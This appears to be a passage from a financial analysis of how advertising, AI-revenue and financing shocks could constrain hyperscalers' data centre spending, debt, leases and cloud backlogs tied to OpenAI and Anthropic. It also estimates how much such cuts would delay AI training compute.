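Alphabet's free cash flow had already turned negative in the second quarter, at −$5.9 billion, three quarters ahead of its trend. Meta's turned negative a year early. Capex grew faster than Epoch AI's trend at both companies, rising 114% at Alphabet and 80% at Meta in the third quarter. Operating cash flow also fell short of the trend, dropping 13% at Alphabet and growing only about 9% at Meta. Microsoft's free cash flow was positive partly because late deliveries from suppliers held down its capex, as 王 reported. Microsoft also relies more than the others on finance leases, which cash capex leaves out.

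By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies had $62 billion of free cash flow in the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. S&P Global Ratings expects the five hyperscalers and SpaceX, as a group, to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. A forecast in 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026) has the cloud giants' free cash flow reaching a low of −$200 billion in 2027, assuming that their profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) grows 30% a year until 2029.

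### Buybacks and cash reserves

Buybacks are usually the easiest spending to stop, because a company has no obligation to continue them. Meta's $27.9 billion of buybacks in 2022 would have covered about three quarters of the $38 billion it would lose in an advertising shock today. Meta (2025) bought back $3.2 billion of shares in the third quarter of 2025, but its results for the first half of 2026 show dividends but no buybacks. Cancelling those dividends would save about $5.4 billion a year, though investors often take a dividend cut as a sign of trouble.

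Meta held $90.3 billion in reserves of cash and securities at the end of June 2026, more than twice as much as at the end of 2022 (Meta, 2026). Its long-term debt rose much faster over the same period, from $9.9 billion to $83.7 billion. In the first half of 2026, long-term debt rose by $25 billion and reserves by $9 billion, so reserves minus long-term debt shrank from $23 billion to less than $7 billion.

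Spending reserves is much like borrowing in the view of lenders and rating agencies, who look closely at net debt, which is debt minus cash. If Meta spends $10 billion of its reserves, its net debt rises by $10 billion, just as it would if it sold $10 billion of bonds and spent the proceeds. Reserves mainly give a company more time, because it can use them when nobody wants to lend.

### Bonds

Debt has replaced most of the missing cash. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, calculates that the five hyperscalers' additional borrowing rose from 9% of their capex in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. Their total debt reached about $700 billion. So far in 2026, Amazon has issued about $63 billion of bonds, Alphabet $45 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, according to 中财网.

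The hyperscalers can carry this debt because their profits have grown too. Since the end of 2024, their debt has risen by $365 billion and their annual EBITDA by $323 billion. Every hyperscaler except Oracle has total debt of around one year's EBITDA or less.

Borrowing has become expensive. Moltzen (2026) reports in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet raised $50 billion and €15 billion in the eight days to 5 November. On notes due in 2046, Oracle agreed to pay 8.65% a year and Meta 7.35%. Microsoft paid 6.15% on its notes. The hyperscaler bonds that mature in 2027 carry rates between 0.8% and 4.55% but total only about $15 billion. Replacing them at today's rates would add well under $1 billion a year to the group's interest costs, much less than new borrowing adds.

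The size of the bond market also limits how much hyperscalers can borrow. The US Federal Reserve estimates that debt for advanced computing made up about 31% of non-financial companies' sales of investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default) in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. Bond funds usually limit how much they hold in one company or industry, so at some point they will buy more only at a higher interest rate. Investors asked for 2.5 times the amount on offer in a recent $25 billion Amazon bond sale, compared with 3.2 times in March. The sales may also raise interest rates for other borrowers. Research by AMRO, which monitors Asian economies, found that hyperscalers' bond announcements pushed up the yield on ten-year US government bonds by nearly 0.04 percentage points, according to Newsroom America. Brill (2026), who heads North American investment-grade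 credit at the fund manager Invesco, argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may set the pace of the AI build-out.

Oracle is closest to the limit. On 9 July S&P cut its rating from BBB to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, citing rising capex, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Another cut would stop funds that can buy only investment-grade debt from buying Oracle's bonds. Credit default swaps on Oracle, which pay out if it defaults, had already become more expensive. In July 2024 a buyer of five-year protection on $10 million of its debt received about $260,000 upfront. By the end of November 2026 the buyer had to pay about $1 million upfront. The buyer also paid a yearly fee in both cases. Oracle's difficulties come from building data centres faster than its own cash allows, not from advertising.

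### New shares

Companies usually prefer borrowing to selling shares, because new shareholders are entitled to part of all future profits, but Alphabet sold shares while it could still borrow easily. In June 2026 it announced an $80 billion share sale and raised the total to $84.75 billion a day later, the largest by any listed company. About $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI capex, including $10 billion of shares sold privately to Berkshire Hathaway. Alphabet planned to sell the other $40 billion gradually at market prices, mostly to cover the tax due when employees receive shares as pay. It would otherwise have paid that tax from its own cash, so these sales also free money for data centres.

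The sale diluted existing shareholders only slightly, since the full $84.75 billion would be less than 3% of Alphabet at its late-October value of roughly $3.5 trillion. FactSet thinks Alphabet also wanted to raise the money before Anthropic and OpenAI went public and competed for the same investors.

Meta plans to create a class of publicly traded non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to support future investment, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Selling these shares would not reduce Zuckerberg's voting control, so he would have one less reason to avoid selling equity.

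In January, Bank for International Settlements economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) doubted in *Financing the AI boom* that share sales would help much. They thought AI share prices were too volatile, and new shares too costly to existing owners, to pay for long-lived data centres. Five months later, Alphabet's share sale showed that the largest companies could raise a lot this way when prices were high. Their warning still applies to a downturn, because share prices would probably fall just when a company needed the money.

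### Leases and jointly owned data centres

Leasing lets a company use a data centre without paying to build it. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes a common arrangement:

1. The hyperscaler and outside investors set up a separate company to build or buy the data centre.
2. The investors put in most of the equity, and the hyperscaler takes a minority stake, as Meta did with its 20% shares in Louisiana and Texas.
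3. The new company borrows the rest, often from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies.
4. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, and may also guarantee part of the project's value.
5. The rent repays the lenders.

Most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet, although lenders rely on its promise to pay rent. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing".

These commitments have grown quickly. Moody's, another rating agency, counted $662 billion of leases that had not yet begun at the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). FactSet put the total at about $820 billion in July. By November the Federal Reserve estimated more than $1 trillion for a group of seven large technology companies, plus another $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg,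 2026) reports that these commitments have grown faster than the companies' debt.

Most of these figures are totals of all future payments, so they look larger than an equivalent debt. A lease that costs $1 billion a year for 15 years appears as $15 billion, but at a 7% interest rate, a company would need only about $9 billion today to make all the payments.

### Why commitments make a cut harder

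A lease or an advance order lets a company delay payment, but it must still pay later even if advertising does poorly. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases that had not begun and other obligations equal more than six years of its current operating cash flow. The burden in any one year is much smaller, because the payments are spread over several years and some of the purchases are chips that Alphabet will sell to other companies.

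Meta's commitments have grown faster. Its leases that had not yet begun were worth $183 billion at the end of March, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its quarterly filing. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* reports that they reached $279 billion by the end of June, and that Meta signed about $68 billion more in July. Meta also had $349 billion of other non-cancelable contracts.

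If Meta paid for the $347 billion of leases evenly over 15 years, the rent would be about $23 billion a year, or 18% of its current operating cash flow. This is a rough estimate, because the leases start at different times until 2036 and run for between one and 30 years. Rent would already have lowered Meta's operating cash flow by 2029, and an advertising shock that year would reduce it further.

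The shift toward equipment also makes spending harder to stop. FactSet expects computing equipment to make up about 60% of capex in 2026, up from 43% in 2022. Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings, so more of each year's budget will go to replacing old machines, and a company that skips those purchases will lose capacity it already has.

Commitments therefore protect data centre spending in the first months of a shock, because chip deliveries and construction continue. They also leave managers fewer ways to cut spending, so a long shortfall would use up reserves and borrowing capacity faster.

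### The advertising shock at Meta and Alphabet

Multiplying Meta's third-quarter figures by four gives yearly revenue of about $258 billion, operating cash flow of $131 billion and capex of $140 billion. Meta therefore already needs about $9 billion a year from reserves or investors. If advertising revenue came in 15% below plan, Meta would lose $38 billion in revenue, and the gap would grow to about $46 billion. The table applies the same method to Alphabet, whose loss is again net of lower partner payments. All figures are in billions of dollars a year, before tax savings and cost cuts.

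| | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 131 | 169 |
| Capex | 140 | 206 |
| Funding gap before the shock | 9 | 36 |
| Cash lost in the shock | 38 | 39 |
| Funding gap after the shock | 46 | 76 |
| Gap after the shock, as a share of capex | 33% | 37% |

If Meta and Alphabet could not raise money or use their reserves, Meta would have to cut capex by a third and Alphabet by slightly more. Those cuts are two to three times the largest cut that Lewellen and Lewellen's estimates imply, because the estimates come from firms that could replace part of the lost cash.

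Meta could cover the $46 billion gap. Its reserves at the end of June were almost twice that amount, and its long-term debt was slightly smaller than its reserves. If it borrowed the whole amount at 7.35%, it would pay $3.4 billion a year in interest, less than 3% of its current operating cash flow. After the shock, its net debt would be about $40 billion, or 0.4 times its reduced operating cash flow. FactSet puts the usual downgrade thresholds for the four stronger hyperscalers at 1.0 to 1.5 times EBITDA. EBITDA is normally larger than operating cash flow, so Meta's net debt would be an even smaller multiple of EBITDA.

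Tax savings and cost cuts would shrink the gap. If Meta's tax bill fell by 24% of the lost income, in line with its third-quarter tax rate, the gap would be about $37 billion. The cash saving could be smaller, since tax deductions for new equipment may already have lowered the bill. Meta could also cut spending on Reality Labs. It could sell spare computing power to other companies, an option Zuckerberg described in 2026 as "definitely on the table".

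Alphabet's baseline is too high in one respect because it counts a one-off $5.2 billion European fine four times. Without the fine, both of Alphabet's gaps would be about $21 billion smaller. Alphabet raised $41 billion from bonds and shares in the third quarter, slightly more than it would lose in a year of the shock.

The growth in planned spending matters more than the shock. Gerut reports that Alphabet's capex is expected to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027, an increase about two and a half times the $39 billion that the shock would cost. Even if operating cash flow grew 23%, to $208 billion, Alphabet would need $92 billion of outside money in 2027 without a shock and about $131 billion with one. Investors who expected to provide $92 billion would have to find over 40% more while Alphabet's main business was shrinking.

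### When outside money becomes scarce

In the financing shock, new debt and equity become scarce or expensive for a year. The market's reaction to Alphabet's October 2026 results hints at how that might begin. The day after the results, Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% to $283.82, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026), and intraday estimates put the loss in market value at $480 billion to $511 billion. 王 reports that it was Alphabet's largest one-day fall since it went public.

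Investors had several reasons to sell Alphabet shares. Search had grown more slowly than expected, and the company had an $8.7 billion paper loss on its stakes in other companies. The analyst Luke Lango argued that investors were punishing Alphabet for paying for AI with shareholders' money. Shares in Meta and Amazon, which also had negative free cash flow, fell after their results too, while investors welcomed Microsoft's. This pattern fits Lango's view, but it is weak evidence that cash flow was the cause, because Microsoft also reported faster cloud growth than expected.

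A 12.64% fall in its share price means that Alphabet must sell 14% more shares to raise the same amount. Lenders were still willing to fund the company, which was one of the four that sold bonds in the same week.

If both groups refused, a company could draw only on its operating cash flow and reserves. Meta's spending forecast implies capex of around $54 billion in the fourth quarter, much higher than in the third. If Meta kept that pace and generated cash at the third-quarter rate per dollar of sales, its reserves would last about 15 months, or about ten months with the advertising shock. Its reserves could cover the third-quarter gap and its dividends for about six years, but that estimate is misleading because it leaves out the rise in capex. Meta would start to cut spending long before its reserves ran out, since no company plans to run them down to nothing.

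Amazon would have less time relative to its spending, even though it depends much less on advertising. It spent $33.5 billion more than it generated in the third quarter and issued more bonds in 2026 than any other hyperscaler. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan", but that depends on Amazon being able to keep selling bonds. Its cash flow is usually strongest in the fourth quarter, which should help.

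### How far to trust the reassuring views

Aldasoro and colleagues judged that the AI boom posed only moderate risks to the financial system. AI investment was about 1% of US GDP by mid-2025 and had risen about half as much as technology investment did in the 1990s dot-com boom. Since then, the four largest spenders have borrowed far more, and their capex rose 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues also found that the dot-com boom, though small relative to GDP, was followed by the sharpest slowdown of the investment booms they compared, so the size of a boom is a poor guide to the damage when it ends.

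Private credit funds charged AI companies about 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers. Share prices, however, implied that AI companies would earn exceptional profits. Either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the returns. If lenders were wrong, interest rates on AI loans could rise suddenly, even if advertising revenue and the AI companies' own profits didn't change.

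FactSet considered downgrades of the four stronger hyperscalers unlikely in the short to medium term. That is reasonable on the usual debt ratios, which would stay within acceptable limits for Meta even after an advertising shock. But those ratios mostly leave out leases that have not begun. Meta has $347 billion of these, with a present value of up to about $210 billion on the earlier assumption of even payments over 15 years and a 7% interest rate. Adding that to Meta's net debt after the shock would raise it from 0.4 to about 2.7 times operating cash flow. The higher figure overstates the danger, because many of the leases start years from now and Meta will earn money from the capacity they provide. The risks S&P watches include debt-like contracts, weak AI revenue and building too much capacity.

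The Federal Reserve similarly said in November that the largest technology companies may be able to absorb losses in a downturn, but that their exposure could be much larger than it appears on their balance sheets. It also found that the largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in financing advanced computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Banks that lost money on smaller data centre developers might lend less to everyone, including hyperscalers that could still repay.

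## Cloud income that depends on AI developers

Two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, account for about half of the future business that the largest cloud companies have under contract. Investors' money still covers roughly half of OpenAI's costs, and Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it now earns. If AI sales fell short of expectations or investors held back, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle would lose cloud income, possibly in the same year that advertising income fell. Cloud income may therefore not offset an advertising slump, even though companies rent servers for reasons that have little to do with marketing budgets.

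### How much of the backlog comes from two customers

A cloud company's backlog is the money customers have contracted to pay for services it has not yet delivered. Parekh, in *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*, attributes more than half of about $2 trillion in backlogs to Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows the backlog and the two developers' part of it, in billions of dollars, for three companies for which both are known.

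| Company | Backlog | As of | Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 664 | September 2026 | About 300, all OpenAI | About 45% |
| Microsoft | 625 | February 2026 | About 281, OpenAI only | 45% |
| Amazon | 464 | April 2026 | About 248 | About 53% |

Oracle's backlog comes from Moadel's *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B* (2026), and Microsoft's figures come from Advisor Perspectives (2026). Amazon's total adds a $100 billion agreement with Anthropic, signed in April, to the $364 billion Amazon reported for the end of March. The contract values for Oracle and Amazon come from a running tally in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The tally counts contracts at face value, including the upper limits of "up to" deals, so it somewhat overstates what the developers must pay.

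Alphabet's dependence on AI developers is harder to estimate. Google Cloud's backlog was $155 billion in September 2025, according to S&P Global (2025), but that figure predates the large chip agreement Google signed with Anthropic in April 2026. Google ranks below Amazon among the suppliers in AIStockWire's tally, so its contracts in that tally total less than $248 billion.

Most of the recent growth in these backlogs came from the same two customers. Microsoft's backlog rose by $327 billion in a year, to $625 billion. Without OpenAI, it would have been about $344 billion, only 15% more than the whole backlog a year earlier. If the earlier backlog already included OpenAI, the backlog from other customers grew by more than 15%.

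AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, which means Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, unless the supplier seriously breaks the agreement. Anthropic can cancel parts of another $218 billion in contracts. No public document gives the cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts.

The developers account for a smaller share of current cloud income than of backlog, which measures future income. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue and operating loss imply running costs of about $21 billion, and Anthropic's revenue and profit margin imply about $15 billion. Even if both had spent all of this on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, the $36 billion would have been about a third of those businesses' combined revenue of $110 billion. The true share is probably well below that, because the developers also pay staff and other compute providers,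 including Oracle and SpaceX.

MZ (2026), a newsletter writer who spent nine years at Microsoft signing large Azure commitments, doubted that two customers could distort such a big industry. That doubt is reasonable for total revenue, since the two would supply a modest part of it, but weaker for growth. The three cloud businesses took in about $39 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is close to the most the two developers could have paid them, so their spending could explain a large part of the increase.

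### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

Figures in the table are in billions of dollars.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, Q3 2026 | 10 | 16.8 |
| Growth on the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | 45% |
| Operating result, Q3 2026 | −10.9, or −13.5 with share awards | About +1.8, adjusted |
| Reserves in autumn 2026 | More than 130 | 131, before its stock market listing |
| Latest fundraising | Seeking up to 20 | 117.6 raised in November |
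| Spending commitments | About 750 by 2030 | About 901 |

OpenAI's revenue had almost tripled in a year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), but its growth then stalled. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, almost the same as in September and nearly 20% below its own expectations for the quarter. Annualised revenue scales current sales up to a full year, so small changes in method can shift it a lot. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in the autumn OpenAI gave investors a figure nearly $20 billion lower than the one it had given a month before. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the slowdown to the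 company's newest model.

OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, up from the $25 billion it forecast in February. At that pace its reserves would last almost three years, but its computing bills are due to rise steeply. Its $750 billion of computing commitments would cost about $176 billion a year if spread evenly from October 2026 to the end of 2030. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027.

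Anthropic already brings in more cash than it spends. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports $3.9 billion of operating cash flow in the first half of 2026 and less than $0.5 billion of capex. The $80 billion loss Anthropic reported for the period came almost entirely from revaluing notes that convert into shares, which used no cash. In the second quarter, the company earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic's third-quarter growth was slow by the company's own standards and expected it to pick up.

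In November Anthropic received $91.6 billion from its stock market listing and $26 billion from a private sale, which takes its reserves to roughly $250 billion. Its commitments are larger and equal more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although half of the total is future rent on leases that have not begun, some of which Anthropic can end. Published totals vary with what they include. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*, gave $517 billion in September. Tully counted $630 billion across seven infrastructure agreements in October, and the $901 billion total dates from November.

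### One circular deal, step by step

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. *Who is paying for AI?* (Bahure, 2026) cites analysts' counts of more than $800 billion in such arrangements. Amazon's deal with OpenAI is one example.

1. In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI's $110 billion funding round, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*.
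2. In the same quarter OpenAI raised its spending commitment to AWS by $100 billion.
3. Amazon's backlog rose by about $120 billion, and OpenAI's promise made up more than 80% of the rise. Amazon books revenue only later, as it delivers the computing.
4. Amazon buys servers and buildings before OpenAI pays to use them, and it has sold about $63 billion of bonds this year. Backlog helps it to borrow, because investors use the figure to forecast revenue, and the companies use it to justify their capex.
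5. OpenAI uses the servers and pays for them. Amazon counts the payments as AWS revenue and can use them to repay its lenders.

If Amazon invests the full $50 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI spends all of it on AWS, Amazon's own money will pay for half of the $100 billion contract. Amazon would record the money it paid out as an investment, which free cash flow excludes, and the money it got back as operating cash flow, which free cash flow includes. Its free cash flow over the contract would therefore be $50 billion higher than if it had given OpenAI computing time in exchange for shares, although its bank balance would be the same.

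The deal can still make sense for Amazon, because it receives a stake in OpenAI and the other $50 billion has to come from OpenAI's customers or other investors. But outsiders treat the whole $100 billion as evidence of demand, even though OpenAI's customers have not yet agreed to pay for any of it.

Anthropic has similar arrangements. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists commitments of up to $5 billion from Microsoft and up to $10 billion from Nvidia in November 2025, announced alongside Anthropic's promise to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. The suppliers' money could cover at most half of that purchase.

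Some lenders depend on an AI developer more directly than Amazon's bondholders do. One company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, has guaranteed $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the lenders would turn to Broadcom, one of Anthropic's suppliers, for repayment.

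### Where the loop breaks

Customers' payments cover only about half of OpenAI's costs, so the loop at OpenAI would break soonest if investors held back. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments during an October fall in AI shares. By December, OpenAI was still struggling to close the smaller round, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). Nvidia, one of OpenAI's suppliers, invested $30 billion in the company, but its chief executive said in March that a larger investment of $100 billion was "not in the cards".

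Anthropic is most vulnerable to losing customers, because it pays its current bills from sales. Its reserves would let it pay for unused capacity for some time, so a fall in sales would take a while to affect Google or Amazon. SpaceX has less protection. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs into 2029, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

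A cloud company that loses such a customer must find someone else to rent the chips it has already bought, while other AI companies may also be cutting back. At the same time, its stake in the customer falls in value and its backlog shrinks, which makes borrowing harder just as cash flow weakens. PitchBook (2026) makes the same point from Anthropic's side, since its largest investors, Amazon and Google, are also its largest commercial partners. Oracle relies on OpenAI for about 45% of its backlog and, since its July downgrade, has the least room to borrow.

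### The BIS model of an investment race

*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper by Rungcharoenkitkul, tries to estimate how much of this investment is excessive. It models AI as a contest for a few dominant positions, in which each company's spending raises its own chance of winning and lowers everyone else's. Because each company ignores the loss to its rivals, it spends more than would be best for the group.

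A textbook contest, much simpler than the BIS model, shows the mechanism. Suppose five companies compete for a prize worth $1,000 billion, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If all five spend *x*, the most profitable choice for each satisfies

**x = prize × (n − 1) / n²**

where *n* is the number of companies. With five companies, *x* is $160 billion. Each has a 20% chance of winning, worth $200 billion, and an expected profit of $40 billion. If all five halved their spending, their chances would stay the same and each would expect a profit of $120 billion. But a company that halved its spending alone would see its chance fall to 11% and its expected profit fall to $31 billion, so none of them cuts.

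Much of the actual spending on AI produces something useful. In the BIS model, under conservative assumptions, investment is about 1.5 times the level that best serves society as a whole, so a third of it is excess. If the same ratio held for the roughly $730 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026, about $240 billion of that would be excess.

Two further features of the model make a bust more likely. Companies commit early to gain a head start, before they know how productive AI will be, so they have already bought the chips if it disappoints. They also finance their spending with debt and by taking stakes in one another. AI chips have few other uses, so when indebted companies have to sell them, the likely buyers are other AI companies that are also in debt. Prices then fall sharply, and the losses grow with the amount of debt. One company's failure can spread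 to others that own a stake in it or have lent it money. In the model, larger booms end in deeper busts, and only a strong improvement in productivity from AI can sustain the boom.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the contest is close to winner-take-most. If several AI developers can prosper side by side, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do today, a company loses less by spending less, and the race weakens. The results depend even more on how customers respond to price. The estimate rises from 1.5 to about three times the efficient level when demand is less elastic, because lower prices then bring in few extra sales and new capacity mostly takes customers from rivals. The fire sales depend on chips having few other uses, and they would be milder if healthy companies were waiting to rent the chips. The calibration also uses company accounts and announced deals, which are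 much better evidence of what companies spend than of what that spending will earn.

The model has some historical support. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) quotes the BIS as saying that the canal, railway and internet booms ended in "an eventual reversal in investment, inducing economy-wide recessions". According to Fortune (2026), the BIS warned in its annual report that competition could lead companies to over-commit, "leaving all firms vulnerable to disappointments in AI payoffs". But a few famous busts aren't a representative sample, and the canals and railways stayed in use for decades, whereas chips last a few years.

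### Why the spending might hold up

In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew 39% at AWS, 48% at Azure and 103% at Google Cloud, and all three were short of capacity (Sean, 2026, *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*). So if OpenAI gave up some of its servers, other customers would probably rent many of them. Excess investment normally leads to empty data centres and falling prices, and those results showed neither.

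This is strong evidence about 2026 but weaker evidence about later years. The companies are building for demand in 2028 and beyond, and part of today's shortage comes from the two developers, which rent computers partly to train models and pay for some of that with investors' money. The shortage can therefore disappear quickly if investors stop funding them.

The contest itself gives a better reason to expect spending to survive an advertising slump. In the five-company example, a company's best level of spending depends on the size of the prize, not on its advertising revenue. If Meta lost 15% of that revenue, the prize would be the same, and cutting spending while its rivals did not would lower its expected profit. A company that believes it is in such a contest should borrow, cancel buybacks or sell shares before it gives up its place. Alphabet's share sale in June, made while it could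 still borrow easily, is consistent with this.

The argument fails if the slump makes money more expensive for one company than for its rivals. In the example, if each dollar of spending cost one company $1.10 while the other four still paid $1, its most profitable level of spending would fall 23%, from $160 billion to about $123 billion. Near the most profitable level, the last few billion dollars barely pay for themselves, so a small rise in cost leads to a large cut. Meta already borrows at a higher rate than Microsoft, and an advertising slump would hurt Meta much more.

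### The AI revenue shock and the advertising shock

In the AI revenue shock, sales of AI services or developers' payments to cloud companies fall well short of plan. The comparison with the advertising shock assumes that revenue at AWS, Azure and Google Cloud is 15% below plan for a year. The table gives the loss at third-quarter rates, in billions of dollars and as a share of each company's operating cash flow, before tax savings and cost cuts. Alphabet's advertising loss is net of lower payments to partners.

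| Company | Advertising shock | Share of operating cash flow | AI revenue shock | Share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 39 | 23% | 18 | 11% |
| Meta | 38 | 29% | 0 | 0% |
| Amazon | 12 | 7% | 28 | 16% |
| Microsoft | 2 | 1% | 20 | 9% |
| Total | 91 | 13% | 66 | 9% |

The advertising shock is larger today, but the difference is shrinking. If both businesses kept growing at their current rates for another year, each shock would cost the four companies just over $100 billion. Cloud income would then protect Alphabet from an advertising slump only if the AI developers were still paying.

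A 15% shortfall would also take much less to cause in cloud computing than in advertising, where it would require a recession that pushed GDP 6–11% below trend. Combined revenue at the three cloud businesses grew 56% in the past year. If the companies had planned for the same growth again, a slowdown to 32% would leave them 15% short. OpenAI missed its own revenue target by more than 15% in a single quarter. If it earned $50 billion in 2027 instead of the planned $105 billion and cut its computing payments by the difference, the cut would equal an eighth of the three businesses' current annual revenue, though Oracle would bear much of it. OpenAI could delay such a cut by spending its reserves.

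The two shocks could arrive together, most likely because of an AI bust. If falling AI investment caused a recession, as the BIS says happened after earlier investment booms, advertising would fall with GDP. A recession that began elsewhere would affect AI sales less. It would reduce budgets for AI software, but many companies buy it to save labour, which they want more in a recession. Some advertising shocks, such as Apple's tracking change in 2021, would barely affect AI sales. OpenAI's own advertising business, at about $1 billion a year in August, is too small to matter.

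The AI revenue shock is more likely to coincide with a financing shock. Aldasoro and colleagues judged that the boom could continue only if AI companies met high earnings expectations. When doubts grew in October, investors sold AI shares and cut their commitments to OpenAI in the same weeks. If both shocks hit together, Amazon would lose cloud income while relying on bond buyers to fund its capex.

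The shocks differ most in their effect on the expected return on new chips. An advertising shock barely changes that return, except for chips used to select ads, so a company has good reason to replace the lost cash and keep building. An AI revenue shock lowers the return, which reduces spending even when cash is plentiful. In the five-company contest, cutting the prize by 30% leads every company to spend 30% less, however much cash they have. A dollar of lost cloud revenue is therefore likely to reduce chip orders more than a dollar of lost advertising revenue would, and reserves or cheap debt would do less to prevent it.

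## From a spending cut to less training compute and later capabilities

A cut in data centre spending affects AI capabilities slowly, because the chips companies already own keep working. Developers can also shift chips from serving users to research, and better software makes up for some of the missing hardware. If chip purchases stopped growing everywhere for a year, new capabilities would probably arrive four months to a year late. The advertising shock alone would probably cause a much shorter delay, since Google and Meta could borrow to cover most of the lost cash.

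### Chips already in use

A company's compute stock is all the AI chips it has in working use, measured by the computation they can do. A simple equation describes how it changes:

**stock next year = 0.85 × stock now + additions**

The 0.85 means 15% of the stock fails or becomes too costly to run each year, so chips last just under seven years on average. Suppose a company starts with 100 units and adds 100 in year 1, ending the year with 185. The table compares additions that grow 60% a year from then on with additions that stay at 100.

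| End of year | Stock if additions grow 60% a year | Stock if additions stay flat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 185 | None |
| 2 | 317 | 257 | −19% |
| 3 | 526 | 319 | −39% |

Even with flat purchases, the stock grows 39% in year 2 and 24% in year 3, because the company buys more chips than it retires. If the company instead bought a third less in year 2 than in year 1, it would add 67 units to the 157 that survived, and the stock would still grow 21%. The stock would shrink only if purchases fell by more than 72%, a deeper cut than Google's in 2009.

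These starting numbers are cautious, because the model's stock of AI computing power grows 85% in year 1, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the stock had just tripled, a one-third cut in purchases would leave growth of about 33%.

The equation counts computation, and a flat budget buys more computation each year as chips improve. OpenAI's data centres did about four times as much computing at the end of 2025 as a year earlier while using about three times as much electricity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so computing per watt rose by about a third. If computing per dollar rose at the same rate, a company that froze its budget would be 8% below the growing path in year 2 and 19% below it in year 3, about half the gaps in the table.

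An advertising shock would probably cause even smaller cuts. The highest estimate from Lewellen and Lewellen's work implied that Meta would cut capex by 17%. If additions in year 2 were 17% below the planned 160 and then returned to plan, the stock would be 9% below plan at the end of year 2 and 4% below plan a year later.

### Delivery lags and queues

Companies order chips and start buildings a year or more before they can use them, so a spending cut takes time to affect how much compute they have. The delay can be longer if they cut construction first. Computing equipment makes up only about 60% of hyperscalers' capex, so a company could cut its budget by a third by spending less on buildings, land and power equipment, and still buy every chip it had planned. Alphabet did this to a lesser degree in 2020, when it moved money from construction to servers. A company that cuts construction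 this way has nowhere to install new chips a year or two later.

In late 2026, deliveries limited Microsoft's spending more than cash did. When supply is short like this, a loss of revenue has less effect on how much computing a company gets. Suppose a company wants 100 units of computing but its suppliers can deliver only 80. If lost revenue leads it to cut its order by 15%, it still wants 85 and still receives 80. If a company cancels chips that others are waiting for, another buyer will probably take them, so the world's stock doesn't fall until no buyers are left waiting.

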